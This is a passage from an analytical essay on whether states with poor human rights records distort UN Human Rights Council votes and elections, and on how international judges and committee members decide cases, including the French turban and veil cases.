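Pakistan, Cuba and Egypt, which all had poor human rights records, proposed 50 of the 70 contested texts that Hug and Lukács studied. EU members were on the losing side in 48 of the 70 votes, including 18 of the 20 on Cuban proposals. *The European Union at the Human Rights Council* similarly finds that EU members vote together impressively well but have little influence on the results.

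These figures do not prove that the proposals were bad. A text counts as contested only if a state votes against it, so the figures partly reflect what European governments chose to oppose. Cuba also introduced 16 resolutions that the Council adopted without a vote.

The largest study of the Council is Lang and Steinert's *The Illiberal Challenge to the Liberal International Order* (2025). Their dataset covers more than 1,500 resolutions from 2006 to 2023, but their analysis stops in 2020 because other data they needed ended there. They rated each resolution by the average human rights record of the governments that sponsored it. Across about 16,000 votes by individual governments, those with good records tended to support highly rated resolutions, and those with poor records tended to support low-rated ones.

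### Why the findings conflict

The three studies differ in much more than their conclusions:

| Study | Votes analysed | Groups taken into account | How the study identifies support for human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boockmann and Dreher | General Assembly, 1980–2002 | World regions | Agreement with four European governments |
| Hug and Lukács | Human Rights Council, 2006–2010 | EU and OIC | The model infers opposing sides from the votes |
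| Lang and Steinert | Human Rights Council, 2006–2020 | None in the main model | Sponsors' records, checked against the wording |

The most important difference between the studies is how they group states. Neighbours may vote alike because they press each other to, or because they have similar governments and beliefs. Boockmann and Dreher's regional measure reflects both, and they warn against reading it as a measure of influence. If abusive governments in a region share a low opinion of human rights resolutions, controlling for how the region votes removes part of the effect being studied. Hug and Lukács similarly object that there is no clear reason why members of the World Bank's regions should vote together. The EU and the OIC do coordinate their members' positions, but membership in them does not capture most other ways states influence each other.

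The studies also make different comparisons. Boockmann and Dreher's preferred model compares each state with itself in other years, so a government that tortured throughout the period and always voted against human rights would provide no evidence of a link. Hug and Lukács compare states with one another, so they would count the same government as strong evidence. Lang and Steinert allow for some states voting yes more often than others, but not for a state's lasting preference for one kind of resolution. These differences cannot be the whole explanation, because a state's record also lost its significance in Boockmann and Dreher's other models once they included region.

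How the studies treat abstentions, and which years and bodies they cover, may also matter. Boockmann and Dreher treated an abstention as a position between yes and no, while Hug and Lukács left abstentions out. The earlier study also covers a decade of the Cold War, and the later two cover a smaller, elected body.

Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2025), in *The Backsliding Bloc?*, examined voting and sponsorship in the Council from 2006 to 2023 and found that democracies whose governments have become more illiberal side with autocracies against the established Western democracies on the most sensitive and intrusive issues. This agrees with Boockmann and Dreher's finding that a state's political freedoms matter to how it votes even when its record on torture does not.

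A government's treatment of its own people seems to help predict its votes in the Council, but states with similar governments also seem to vote as groups often. None of the studies cleanly separates conviction from group loyalty. Pavese (2016), in *Converging Perspectives, Cross-cutting Approaches*, studied 287 Council resolutions from 2006 to 2015 and concluded that the regional groups are more than a formality for filling seats.

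Group voting would make a body's exclusion decisions less accurate even if every member were honest. The Council has 13 seats for Africa, 13 for Asia, 8 for Latin America and the Caribbean, 7 for Western states and 6 for Eastern Europe. If all 47 members judged independently and each was right 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 92% of the time. If each regional group instead voted as one, with the same 60% accuracy, that figure would fall to about 67%. The African and Asian groups could also decide any question together, with 26 of the 47 votes. Real groups are far less united, so the loss of accuracy would be smaller.

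### Where the coding takes a side

Boockmann and Dreher measured states' support for human rights against the votes of four European governments, partly to avoid judging each resolution arbitrarily. But this makes those governments right by definition. When the European position was to abstain, as it was in about a fifth of the votes, the study counted both yes and no as votes against human rights. A developing country could therefore count as an opponent of human rights for supporting a right to food. Boockmann and Dreher got similar results when they treated these abstentions differently, but they kept the same four governments as the standard.

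Lang and Steinert define illiberal human rights norms as those opposed to individual liberty rights, including freedom from torture and unlawful killing. They say they do not mean to rank civil and political rights above economic ones. But their main measure depends on who sponsors a resolution, so a resolution on foreign debt sponsored by an abusive government gets a low rating whatever its content. The finding that abusive governments support such resolutions may therefore show only that these governments support each other's proposals.

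Their second measure avoids this problem. They had a language model pick out the main principles of the Universal Declaration as keywords, then counted how often these words appeared close together in each resolution. The voting pattern was similar, which makes the result more convincing. However, a keyword count does not distinguish resolutions that strengthen a right from those that merely mention it. The Declaration also includes economic and social rights, so it is not a purely liberal standard.

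Whether China or the United States looks more hostile to human rights in Council votes depends on the standard used. Of the large countries in Lang and Steinert's data, China was the least inclined to support resolutions that they rated as friendly to human rights. The two countries cast the same vote on only two of 189 resolutions, and the United States voted against 134 of the 189, while China voted against only 44. On a simple count of votes against the Council's human rights resolutions, the United States would look more hostile. Lang and Steinert's ratings give the opposite impression because they reflect what each government was opposing, which requires a judgment about which resolutions deserve support.

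This view may well be right, but it can't settle whether liberal limits are parochial, because that is the point in dispute. Torture is a safer standard, because even Kausikan's case for Asian values didn't claim an exception for it. So Hug and Lukács's finding that torturing governments vote differently doesn't depend on a liberal view of economic rights or free speech. But it doesn't show that everything those governments support is wrong, as the American change of position on the right to development suggests.

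### Aid, loans and votes

Some governments may vote as they do because a richer state has paid them, not because of their own convictions or their region's. Boockmann and Dreher cite an official memo according to which the United States had subtly "bought" votes in the General Assembly at critical moments. They also cite Lundborg (1998), who found that both the United States and the Soviet Union used aid to win support between 1948 and 1979.

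Governments may have reasons to pay for votes even on non-binding resolutions that pass easily. In Boockmann and Dreher's sample, the average gap between votes for and against was 94. They suggest that governments care about the size of a majority because a larger one gives a norm more moral weight. A vote can also publicly signal loyalty, and the State Department has said that it judges other countries partly by how they vote.

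The best-known study of American aid and Assembly votes is by Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele (2008). They separated aid by type, because governments can spend some kinds more freely than others. They found strong evidence that general budget support and grants with no conditions on where the money is spent bought votes for the American position. This makes sense, because a government has more reason to be grateful for money it controls than for a project a donor runs.

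In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker studied countries that held one of the Security Council's ten rotating seats. US aid to a country rose by 59% when it joined the Council, and UN aid rose by 8%. The increase was larger in years with major diplomatic events, when votes mattered more, and it ended when the country left. That timing makes it hard to attribute the extra aid to the country's needs or to long-standing ties, although it does not prove that the aid changed any particular vote.

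Boockmann and Dreher report Kilby's finding that countries voting with Japan received more funding from the Asian Development Bank from 1987 to 2002. Dreher and Sturm found that countries receiving money from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank voted more often with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. But they found no robust link between votes and aid given directly by G7 governments, and several older studies had found no effect of aid.

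The results can also depend on how researchers count agreement. An influential study by Alberto Alesina and David Dollar (2000) found that donors gave more aid to countries that voted with them. When Häge and Hug repeated the analysis, counting decisions made by consensus and correcting for chance agreement, the link was no longer robust.

Lang and Steinert looked for similar influence by China, which has become a major donor and lender. They tested whether countries were more likely to support a Council resolution if China did, and whether this tendency was stronger in countries that received Chinese money. It was stronger in countries that received large amounts of aid or emergency loans. In their simplest model, the tendency was 42 percentage points stronger among borrowers than among other countries. The gap was 14 points when they compared votes on the same resolution and allowed for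 more differences between countries. This is still substantial, but the estimate depends heavily on the model.

Lang and Steinert warn against concluding that the loans caused the votes. A new government might turn towards China for reasons of its own, then borrow from it and vote with it. Their analysis also leaves out resolutions adopted by consensus, an omission that changed the results in Häge and Hug's work.

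They found no such link with diplomatic visits, membership of China's Belt and Road programme, or Confucius Institutes, which promote Chinese culture abroad. They conclude that China's influence on votes depends on money, but interviews by ISHR suggest that this may be too simple. Interviewees described China as having enormous influence in the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, where it has presented cuts to the UN's human rights budget as a way to improve efficiency and put development first. Some members may find this argument persuasive because it suits their own priorities, whether or not they owe China anything.

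## Rights-abusing states as members of the UN Human Rights Council

If abusive governments tend to vote differently from others, a body of states might judge better without them. The United Nations tried to keep them out in 2006, when it replaced the Commission on Human Rights with the Human Rights Council.

### Why the Council replaced the Commission

The UN's Economic and Social Council elected the Commission's 53 members. Libya chaired the Commission in 2003, and Sudan won re-election in 2004 while its forces and allied militias were killing civilians in Darfur. That December, a panel of eminent persons reported to the United Nations that states had been seeking seats "to protect themselves against criticism or to criticize others".

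The panel still advised against membership criteria, because it thought they would make disputes over seats even more political. It recommended giving every UN member a seat, so that governments would argue about human rights instead of membership. About 15 independent experts would advise them. In Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2004), the advocacy group's UN director accused the panel of giving up and called for criteria based on each state's human rights record.

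According to Limon's *Human Rights Council elections*, the United States wanted a Council of about 15 members, all with good human rights records, while many developing countries wanted one nearly as large as the Commission and open to all states. The General Assembly adopted a compromise by 170 votes to 4, with the United States voting against it and 3 states abstaining.

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Human Rights Council* (2006), divides the Council's 47 seats among five regional groups and gives Africa and Asia together a majority. Members serve three-year terms and cannot serve more than two in a row. The Assembly votes on each candidate separately by secret ballot, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of all UN members, currently 97 of 193. Any state may stand, though voters are supposed to consider its contribution to human rights. The Assembly can suspend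 a member that commits "gross and systematic violations" if two-thirds of the states present and voting agree.

The compromise therefore set no minimum standard for candidates. It relied on voters to reject the bad ones.

### Elections without a contest

States voting in Council elections have rarely had much choice, because regional groups often nominate only as many candidates as they have seats to fill. In October 2026, 15 states stood for 15 seats. ISHR's *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) counts this as the sixth election without competition in any region, after 2008, 2009, 2018, 2021 and 2025. In 13 other years, only one or two of the five regions had more candidates than seats.

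Associated Press' *Human rights groups criticize uncontested election of 15 countries* (2026) reports Human Rights Watch's objections to four of the winners. The group said Burundi had abusive conditions and had carried out no meaningful reform. It said Nigeria needed to ensure accountability for serious crimes in the conflict with the armed group Boko Haram, including crimes by its own security forces. It also said that Brazil's police had killed more than 6,500 people in the previous year, most of them Black, and that Ukraine had unjustly prosecuted civilians who did permitted work, such as teaching, under Russian occupation.

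The states elected to the Council in 2025 included Egypt, India, Pakistan and Vietnam. *United Nations Human Rights Council Elections 2025* (2025), a report by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, notes that the Secretary-General's annual report on reprisals against people who work with the UN had mentioned Egypt every year since 2017. India had not accepted a visit from a UN human rights expert since 2017, and Pakistan had not accepted one since 2012. FIDH also criticised Britain for using counter-terrorism law against the protest group Palestine Action.

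Voters can reject an unopposed candidate by leaving it off their ballots, but such candidates rarely come close to losing. Limon compared the votes in 2021, when all 18 winners were unopposed, with scores for how well each state had cooperated with the UN's human rights bodies. Eritrea had the lowest score and the fewest votes, but its 144 votes were far more than it needed. Among the other 17, states with higher scores tended to get slightly fewer votes. India scored 2 and got 184 votes, while Finland scored 24.5 and got 180. This is a limited test because the scores do not cover how governments treat people at home, but there is little sign in it that voters were rewarding good records.

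Contested elections have sometimes kept abusive governments out. Russia lost to Bulgaria and Albania in 2023, and Saudi Arabia came last in the Asia-Pacific contest in 2024. Inboden's *Defending the Global Human Rights System from Authoritarian Assault* therefore urges democracies to stand as often as they can and leave no seat uncontested. But competition does not always favour the state with the better record. In 2001, the United States lost a contested election for its seat on the old Commission, while Sudan won one.

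### Two suspensions and two withdrawals

The UN General Assembly elected Libya to the Council in May 2010 with 155 votes. In March 2011, it suspended Libya over the government's violent attack on protesters. The Assembly's resolution *Suspension of the rights of membership of the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2011) welcomed a statement by the Arab League, so Libya could not easily dismiss the criticism as Western. The Assembly restored Libya's membership rights that November, after Muammar Gaddafi's government fell.

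In April 2022, after evidence emerged that Russian troops had killed civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Suspension needs a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions, so 93 votes were enough even though they came from less than half of the UN's members. Russia then gave up its seat.

The Assembly has suspended no other member in the Council's 20 years. Gaddafi had been repressing Libyans for four decades when the Assembly elected his government to the Council, which suggests that the Assembly acts more readily against a sudden, highly visible atrocity than against a long record of abuse.

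The United States withdrew from the Council in 2018, won a seat again in 2021 and announced another withdrawal in 2025. In his first term, President Trump accused the Council of bias against Israel. Meyerrose and Nooruddin, in *Trojan Horses in Liberal International Organizations*, provide figures that partly support this accusation. Between 2006 and 2021, the Council adopted 120 resolutions targeting particular states by recorded vote. Of these, 30 targeted Syria, 29 targeted Israel and none targeted China, Saudi Arabia or Cuba. These figures exaggerate Israel's share of the Council's criticism because they leave out resolutions adopted by consensus, including most of those on North Korea. But they are hard to explain by the severity of abuses alone.

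### The vote on Xinjiang

In August 2022, the UN's human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in the Xinjiang region might amount to crimes against humanity. A group of mainly Western states asked the Council to debate the report. On 6 October, the Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. According to Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022), this was only the second time the Council had voted down a motion.

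*UN Human Rights Council voted against debate on human rights violations* (FIDH, 2022) lists the votes of 17 members of the OIC, the association of mostly Muslim states, on whether to debate the treatment of Uyghurs. Twelve voted against the debate, four abstained and only Somalia voted in favour, although the OIC had campaigned for years against the mistreatment of Muslims in Western countries. Most of these states did not support the Uyghurs, despite their shared religion, when the accused state was powerful.

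DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* (2022) attributes the vote against a debate to Chinese lobbying, and OpenGlobalRights' *The Human Rights Council’s failure to protect Uyghurs in China* describes it as part of a trend in which China turns economic power into political influence. China's foreign ministry, quoted in Daily Sabah's *UN human rights body rejects Xinjiang debate after Chinese lobbying*, called the result "a victory for developing countries". Some members may well have agreed that Western states were singling China out, but the vote alone does not show whether members acted on that belief or out of fear or gratitude.

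The motion would have failed by 18 votes to 17 even without China's vote. Dictatorships were only partly responsible for its defeat, because Argentina, Brazil, India and Mexico all abstained, and the motion would have passed if any three of them had supported it.

The next day, the Council voted 17 to 6, with 24 abstentions, to appoint an expert to monitor human rights in Russia. Both motions received 17 votes in favour, but far fewer members voted against the one on Russia.

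### Whether membership affects who gets condemned

The Commission's record was somewhat better than its reputation. *The Politics of Shame* (2006), by James Lebovic and Erik Voeten, examined which countries the Commission targeted and punished from the 1970s to 2001. During the Cold War, a country's alliances, power and membership of the Commission strongly influenced whether it was targeted and punished. Afterwards these factors mattered less, and how badly a government treated its people mattered more. Abusive governments could still win seats while this improvement took place, so it did not depend on excluding them.

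Hug (2013), in *Targets and Perpetrators*, gives a less favourable picture of both the Commission and the Council, finding that the states targeted by resolutions did not necessarily have worse records than the states that sponsored them. This is compatible with Lebovic and Voeten's finding, because they compared the Commission's targets with countries in general. If one very abusive government sponsors a resolution against another, the target may have a worse record than most countries but not a worse one than the sponsor. Hug also found that when abusive governments sponsored resolutions against particular countries, members divided very differently than they did on other texts.

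Hug (2016), in *Dealing with human rights in international organizations*, compared votes over 17 years and found that the main lines of conflict remained after the Council replaced the Commission, while polarisation rose slightly. The reform barely restricted who could join, so the comparison cannot show what strict membership criteria would have achieved.

Meyerrose and Nooruddin's study of the 120 targeted resolutions provides better evidence that members' politics matter. They classified a state as a backsliding democracy if it was a democracy in 1995 and had since fallen by at least 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of democracy. After adjusting for differences such as a state's current level of democracy, they found that the ratio of "no" votes to "yes" votes was about twice as high among backsliders as among other states. For example, if a similar state that had not backslid voted no once for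 every four yes votes, a backslider would vote no about twice.

The current level of democracy mattered even more. In the study's model, a democracy score half a point lower multiplies the same ratio by about 3.7. Admitting only stable democracies would therefore probably produce larger majorities for condemning particular countries. But the study covers only resolutions that the Council adopted, so it does not show how many others would have passed with a different membership.

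In the Xinjiang vote, the effect was too small to change the result. Of the six participating states that Meyerrose and Nooruddin list as backsliders, Poland voted for the debate, Bolivia and Venezuela voted against it, and Brazil, India and Ukraine abstained. Without those six, the motion would still have lost, by 17 votes to 16.

Keeping a state off the Council does not remove its influence either. The only earlier motion to fail, in October 2021, would have extended an investigation into war crimes in Yemen. Members rejected it by 21 votes to 18, with 7 abstentions. Saudi Arabia, which led the military coalition under investigation, had lost its bid for a seat the year before, but it could still lobby members.

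### The case for letting everyone in

Defenders of open membership argue that governments find it harder to dismiss criticism from a body that includes them and their friends. Some evidence for this comes from the Universal Periodic Review, which examines every UN member's human rights record and lets any other state recommend changes. In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Voeten found that governments accepted recommendations from allies more often than very similar ones from other states. Allies were also more lenient with each other, so the states whose criticism was most likely to be accepted were less inclined to offer it.

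The review also lets governments criticise those that usually criticise them. Meyerrose and Nooruddin found that backsliding states raised about 17% more issues than other states when reviewing 19 long-established democracies. They interpret this as a challenge to the Western-led order, and that may often be the motive. Sen's argument for outside scrutiny still applies, because a hostile government can be right about a rich country's prisons. Because the review has no vote, it makes use of what such governments notice without letting them decide the outcome.

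Defenders can also point out that the Council has investigated many governments despite its membership. It has set up fact-finding missions on Ukraine, Sudan, and Israel and the Palestinian territories, and appointed investigators for Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. In an interview with the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2026), the UN official Eric Tistounet counted 39 special sessions in the Council's 20 years, most of them about violations in a particular country. The Commission held only five. He acknowledged that the Council had not dealt with every situation that deserved attention.

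Open membership may not be the reason for this. A third of the Council's members can call a special session, so 16 states are enough even if the other 31 object. The 17 states that supported the Xinjiang debate could have called one if they had been willing to act together, although a majority could still have rejected any resolution they proposed. This rule lets a minority raise a subject, and it would do the same in a body with strict membership criteria.

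The Council's broad membership also lends authority to its mistakes. If only Western states had voted on Xinjiang, China could have dismissed a condemnation as biased, but it could not have claimed victory on behalf of developing countries. Likewise, if an exclusion body open to everyone admitted a value system because powerful members protected it, the body's diversity would make the decision look impartial.

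### Criteria that assume the answer

Strict membership criteria raise a different problem for a body that decides which values to exclude. If its founders bar anyone whose values they consider abhorrent, they make the most important exclusion decision themselves before the body has met, and its members may agree with them only because the founders chose people who would. If the founders bar nobody, members with abhorrent values can vote on their own case and trade votes to win it.

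The founders could let the holders of a value system argue their case but not vote on it. This would remove a conflict of interest without judging anyone's values. Allies could still protect each other, as they did when 18 states besides China voted against the Xinjiang debate.

A narrow rule against something almost everyone condemns, such as torture or mass killing, would depend less on the founders' outlook, but someone would still have to decide whether a government had broken it. The Council's standard for suspension is already fairly narrow, and a two-thirds majority has applied it only twice.

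The founders could also set criteria for how prospective members treat the process of judgment, such as requiring them to admit investigators, release relevant information and leave witnesses unpunished. These requirements are easier to justify to people who disagree about almost everything else, because no body can judge well without evidence. They are still not neutral, since some value systems prize secrecy or obedience. They would also be incomplete, since a government can welcome UN visitors and still repress its people. Qatar did more than twice as well as Luxembourg in the 2021 scores for cooperation.

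The rule against punishing witnesses would need strict enforcement, because a single arrest may silence people who have seen abuses. If the Assembly had barred governments that persistently faced allegations of reprisals, Egypt and Vietnam would have struggled to qualify in 2025. The Secretary-General's reports had mentioned Vietnam in 9 of 11 years. Either government could have become eligible by leaving witnesses alone, without changing its official view of free speech, religion or the family.

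## How international judges and experts decide

Even if parties cannot vote on their own case, the other governments on the body still tell their delegates how to vote. An alternative is to appoint judges or experts who serve as individuals. Governments usually nominate them too, so this might help less than expected. Many courts and committees publish members' votes or dissents, so researchers can check whether members side with their own states or with similar ones.

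### Loyalty to whoever made the appointment

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has 15 judges of different nationalities. A state with no judge of its own on the bench may appoint one for its case. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appointed them, voting for their home state about 90% of the time. Judges also favoured states about as rich as their own, and there was weaker evidence that they favoured states with similar political systems.

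If each side has one judge who is loyal to it, the two votes cancel out. A bias towards states about as wealthy as the judge's own does not cancel out in this way, because it can affect every judge on the bench. The outcome of a dispute between a rich state and a poor one could then depend on how many judges come from rich countries.

The evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is more encouraging. The Court has one judge for each member state, and the judge elected for the accused state always sits in chamber cases. *The Impartiality of International Judges* (Voeten 2008) examined the Court's dissents and found no sign that judges systematically followed cultural or geopolitical loyalties. It found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments. Judges from former socialist countries, however, were more likely to find violations by their own governments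 and by other former socialist ones.

These judges differ mainly in how ready they are to rule against governments at all. According to Voeten's earlier article, *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, governments that favoured European integration had appointed more activist judges, while the judges' legal traditions and their home countries' human rights records did not explain the difference. Governments that cannot instruct judges can therefore still choose ones who share their outlook.

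Until 2010, the Court's judges served six-year terms and could stand for re-election only if their government nominated them. They now serve a single nine-year term. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that after the change, more of the judges' separate opinions criticised the states that had appointed them and fewer defended those states.

Governments may choose people who already agree with them, or the appointment itself may make people more sympathetic to them, and none of these studies can fully separate the two effects. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, isolated the effect of appointment with an experiment on professional arbitrators, the private judges who settle disputes between companies and states. They described an invented case and asked how the two sides should divide the legal costs. They told some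 arbitrators, chosen at random, that one of the parties had appointed them, while others did not know who had.

*Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* (Puig, Wolters Kluwer) reports an experiment with 266 participants, in which those appointed by a party were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay. The appointments were random, so the arbitrators' prior sympathies cannot explain the gap. However, the experiment measured individual reactions to a short description, and a tribunal of three might correct them.

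*The David Effect* (2017), a companion experiment with 257 arbitrators, found that they were more likely to reimburse a winning state's costs if the state was poor than if it was rich. So the arbitrators had sympathy for the weaker party as well as loyalty to whoever appointed them.

If the holders of each value system could nominate a member of an exclusion body to hear their case, they would pick people already on their side, and appointment would make those members more loyal to them. Concealing who nominated whom might reduce that added loyalty, although a reader of Puig's article objected that arbitrators would soon guess from the arguments. Concealment would not stop nominators from picking sympathetic members. Single terms are easier to enforce than concealment, and they remove the hope of reappointment.

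### The Human Rights Committee's 8,317 votes

The best evidence on a body with a worldwide membership comes from the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which rules on complaints that individuals bring against states. *Voting Patterns and Diversity of Backgrounds in the United Nations Human Rights Committee* (Shikhelman, 2023) covers the 8,317 votes that members cast on all 571 complaints the Committee decided on their merits between 1997 and 2013. In 84% of these votes, the member found that the state had violated at least one right.

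Shikhelman asked whether members treat a right differently if their own country respects it, such as whether an expert from a country with a free press votes differently in free speech cases. The study found no detectable difference for political rights, assembly, speech, religion or women's rights. For fair trials, the direction of the effect depended on the statistical model.

Migration and asylum cases were the exception. In every model, members from countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, were more likely to side with the state in these cases. In the simplest model, their odds of doing so were about 2.2 times those of members from non-OECD countries with the same human rights scores. If a member from a non-OECD country would side with the state 25% of the time, a member from an OECD country with the same scores would do so about 43% of the time.

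In *Shakeel v. Canada* (2013), for example, Canada did not believe a Christian priest who said he had fled persecution in Pakistan, and it decided to deport him. The majority held that deporting him would violate his rights. Six of the seven dissenters came from OECD countries, and they saw no sign that the Canadian authorities had acted arbitrarily.

Almost all the migration complaints were against OECD states, so these members may have been protecting the interests of countries like their own. They may also have sincerely believed that such countries examine asylum claims carefully. Either motive would produce the same votes. But about half the members came from OECD countries, a large share for a group with a common interest in the outcome.

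Members from OECD countries also tended to favour states in other kinds of case, though less strongly. The tendency disappears in some of the models that adjust for each individual member, but those models are a poor test because they rely on changes during a member's time on the Committee, and a member's country rarely joins the OECD in that time. Oddly, members from countries where the government seldom tortures or kills were, by contrast, somewhat more likely to vote against states.

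The finding of no effect elsewhere is weaker for some rights than for others. Only about seven of the 571 cases concerned women's rights, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Several of the human rights scores also had only three possible values, so quite different countries received the same score.

A government's own record helps to predict its votes in the Human Rights Council, but the record of an expert's home country is a poor predictor of how the expert will vote. Shikhelman's *Geopolitics and Culture in the United Nations Human Rights Committee* found some geographical and political patterns, but they usually made no difference to the Committee's final decision. Members who had worked as diplomats or officials were, if anything, less inclined to side with states.

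This independence from governments may come with less variety among members. Of the 57 people who served in the period, 30 had been academics, and many had studied or worked abroad, usually in the West. They may have shared a professional outlook, which would make the Committee a poor check on prejudices common among human rights lawyers.

The Committee's procedure also discourages disagreement. One member drafts a decision with UN staff, a working group of five discusses complaints, and the other members then receive a text that already reaches a conclusion. About two-thirds of the decisions have no separate opinion. If members tend to accept the draft, its author has the same influence as the "opinion leader" in Karge's voting model. Outsiders cannot test this because the Committee does not reveal who drafted each decision.

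### What members know from experience

Experience may matter more for which facts a member notices than for how they vote. Many Latin American governments in the 1970s and 1980s kidnapped and killed their opponents and then denied knowing anything about them. Families who took such a case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had difficulty because the state had hidden the evidence and no article of the regional treaty mentioned disappearance.

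In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the Court overcame both problems. It held that complainants could rely on proof that the state carried out or tolerated a systematic practice of disappearances, together with evidence connecting the victim to that practice. If the state had also failed to investigate properly, the Court could find violations of existing rights, including the right to life. Shikhelman reports the argument that judges from Latin America were ready to develop these rules because they knew how widespread disappearances were.

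This is plausible but hard to prove without a comparable group of judges from elsewhere. One of the Court's members, Thomas Buergenthal, was an American who had survived Auschwitz as a child. The Human Rights Committee, with members from several continents, had already held in *Bleier v. Uruguay* (1982) that a missing man's family could not bear the whole burden of proof when only the government had access to the facts. Outsiders could therefore reach a similar rule, at least once Latin American families had told them what was happening.

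The trial of Jean-Paul Akayesu, a Rwandan mayor, shows more directly how one member can add information. Navanethem Pillay, the only woman among the judges, questioned witnesses about sexual violence on her own initiative. Prosecutors later added rape to the charges, and in 1998 the Rwanda tribunal held for the first time that rape could be an act of genocide. Studies of how women judges vote find much narrower effects. At the European Court, Voeten found that women judges were more likely to support discrimination claims brought by women. At the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, one study found that women judges gave harsher sentences to men who had assaulted women but did not otherwise vote differently.

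When a body judges an unfamiliar community, a member like Pillay could help before the vote by asking about facts that would otherwise not affect the decision.

### Turbans and veils before two bodies

These studies compare members of the same body. Testing whether a global body decides differently from a regional one requires similar cases that went to both. French rules on religious dress have produced several. A French resident can complain either to the European Court in Strasbourg or to the Human Rights Committee in Geneva.

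| French rule | European Court | Human Rights Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Bareheaded photographs on official documents | *Mann Singh* (2008): complaint rejected | *Ranjit Singh* (2011) and *Mann Singh* (2013): violation |
| No conspicuous religious dress in state schools | *Jasvir Singh* (2009): complaint rejected | *Bikramjit Singh* (2012): violation |
| No face coverings in public | *S.A.S.* (2014): no violation, by 15 votes to 2 | *Yaker* and *Hebbadj* (2018): violation |

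Shingara Mann Singh, a Sikh, complained to both bodies. France refused to renew his driving licence with a photograph of him in a turban, although it had accepted such photographs before. The Court dismissed his complaint as manifestly ill-founded, meaning it saw no arguable case. It reasoned that the police need to identify drivers, that the risk of forgery had grown, and that states may decide how to deal with this.

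Singh then took a dispute over his passport to the Committee and won. The Committee had already ruled in favour of Ranjit Singh, an elderly refugee who needed a residence permit. It pointed out that a turban leaves the face visible. France had not explained why a bareheaded photograph would make a man who always wore a turban easier to identify, or how it would prevent fraud.

In 2004, a secondary school near Paris expelled two pupils, Jasvir Singh and Bikramjit Singh, for wearing a *keski*, a small cloth that Sikhs wear under or in place of a turban. In Jasvir's case, the Court held that the ban protected the constitutional principle of secularism and applied to every religion. It added that pupils who refused to comply could continue their education elsewhere, for instance by correspondence. In Bikramjit's case, the Committee accepted that secularism was a legitimate aim but found no evidence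 that his *keski* had threatened other pupils or order at the school. It concluded that France had punished him because he belonged to a category of people rather than because of his own conduct.

The face-veil cases had the fullest reasoning. In *S.A.S.*, the Court rejected most of France's arguments. It found a ban covering all public places too broad to be justified by safety alone, and held that a state could not rely on equality between the sexes to ban something that women themselves defended. But it accepted the argument from "living together", the idea that people in a shared space should be able to see each other's faces, as part of protecting the rights of others, and left the choice to France.

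The two dissenters, from Germany and Sweden, objected that this sacrificed concrete rights to an abstract principle. The Committee took much the same view four years later. It called "living together" vague, and said that nobody has a right not to be disturbed by other people's veils. It also thought the ban could leave the women it was supposed to protect confined to their homes.

### Why the answers differed

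The Committee's worldwide membership probably does not explain the difference, because neither body divided along cultural lines. The Court's two dissenters were Europeans. The two Committee members who would have upheld the veil ban were Yadh Ben Achour, a Tunisian jurist, and a Portuguese member. Shikhelman also found that the state of religious freedom in members' home countries did not predict their votes on religion.

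Under the doctrine of the margin of appreciation, the European Court of Human Rights leaves states some latitude on matters where European practice differs. The classic statement of the doctrine is in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), a case about a schoolbook that an English court had condemned as obscene. The Court reasoned that Europe had no uniform idea of morals and that national authorities were better placed than international judges to say what their own societies required. The margin is narrower where most member states agree, and wider on questions of religion and the state.

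The Committee has refused to adopt this doctrine, and in 2011 it said so explicitly about free expression. It therefore asked France to prove that each restriction was necessary, while the Court asked whether France's choice fell within an acceptable range. In *S.A.S.*, the majority rejected all but one of France's justifications and would have found it very hard to uphold the ban without a wide margin. Only two of the Court's 47 member states, France and Belgium, had such a ban at the time. The ban would have looked parochial under the headcount test, but the Court took the variety of European practice as a reason to defer to France.

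The doctrine is meant to respect local knowledge. The legal theorist Torbisco-Casals (2021) warns in *The legitimacy of international courts* that deference to national institutions fails when those institutions are unfair to minorities, because it can then reinforce the minorities' subordination. Sikhs are a small minority in France, and parliament passed the 2004 law mainly with headscarves in mind, so it had little reason to consider the *keski*.

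The Court may have been more cautious because its judgments are binding and governments that dislike them can threaten to leave, as prominent British politicians have done. The Committee's decisions, which it calls "views", are not formally binding. Shikhelman cites a 2011 count in which states had fully carried out only about 12% of them. France kept its rules on photographs, schools and veils. A body can more easily be strict when its rulings have few consequences, so the Committee's members might have hesitated more if France had been obliged to comply.

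The treaties' texts also differ slightly. Both let a state restrict religious practice to protect the rights of others, but the Covenant limits this to "fundamental" rights. That word made it harder to count a preference for seeing people's faces as one of those rights. It did not affect the dispute over photographs, which was about safety and fraud.

Complainants also chose which body would hear their case. They normally get one attempt, because France does not let the Committee consider a matter that another international body has already examined. After Mann Singh lost at the Court, Sikh campaigners had good reason to take similar cases to the Committee. This explains why the Committee received those cases, but not why it disagreed with the Court. The women's positions in the veil cases also differed slightly. Courts had fined Yaker and Hebbadj, while the woman known as S.A.S. had challenged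 the law without being punished under it. The Court heard her case anyway, and its reasoning did not depend on the lack of a fine.

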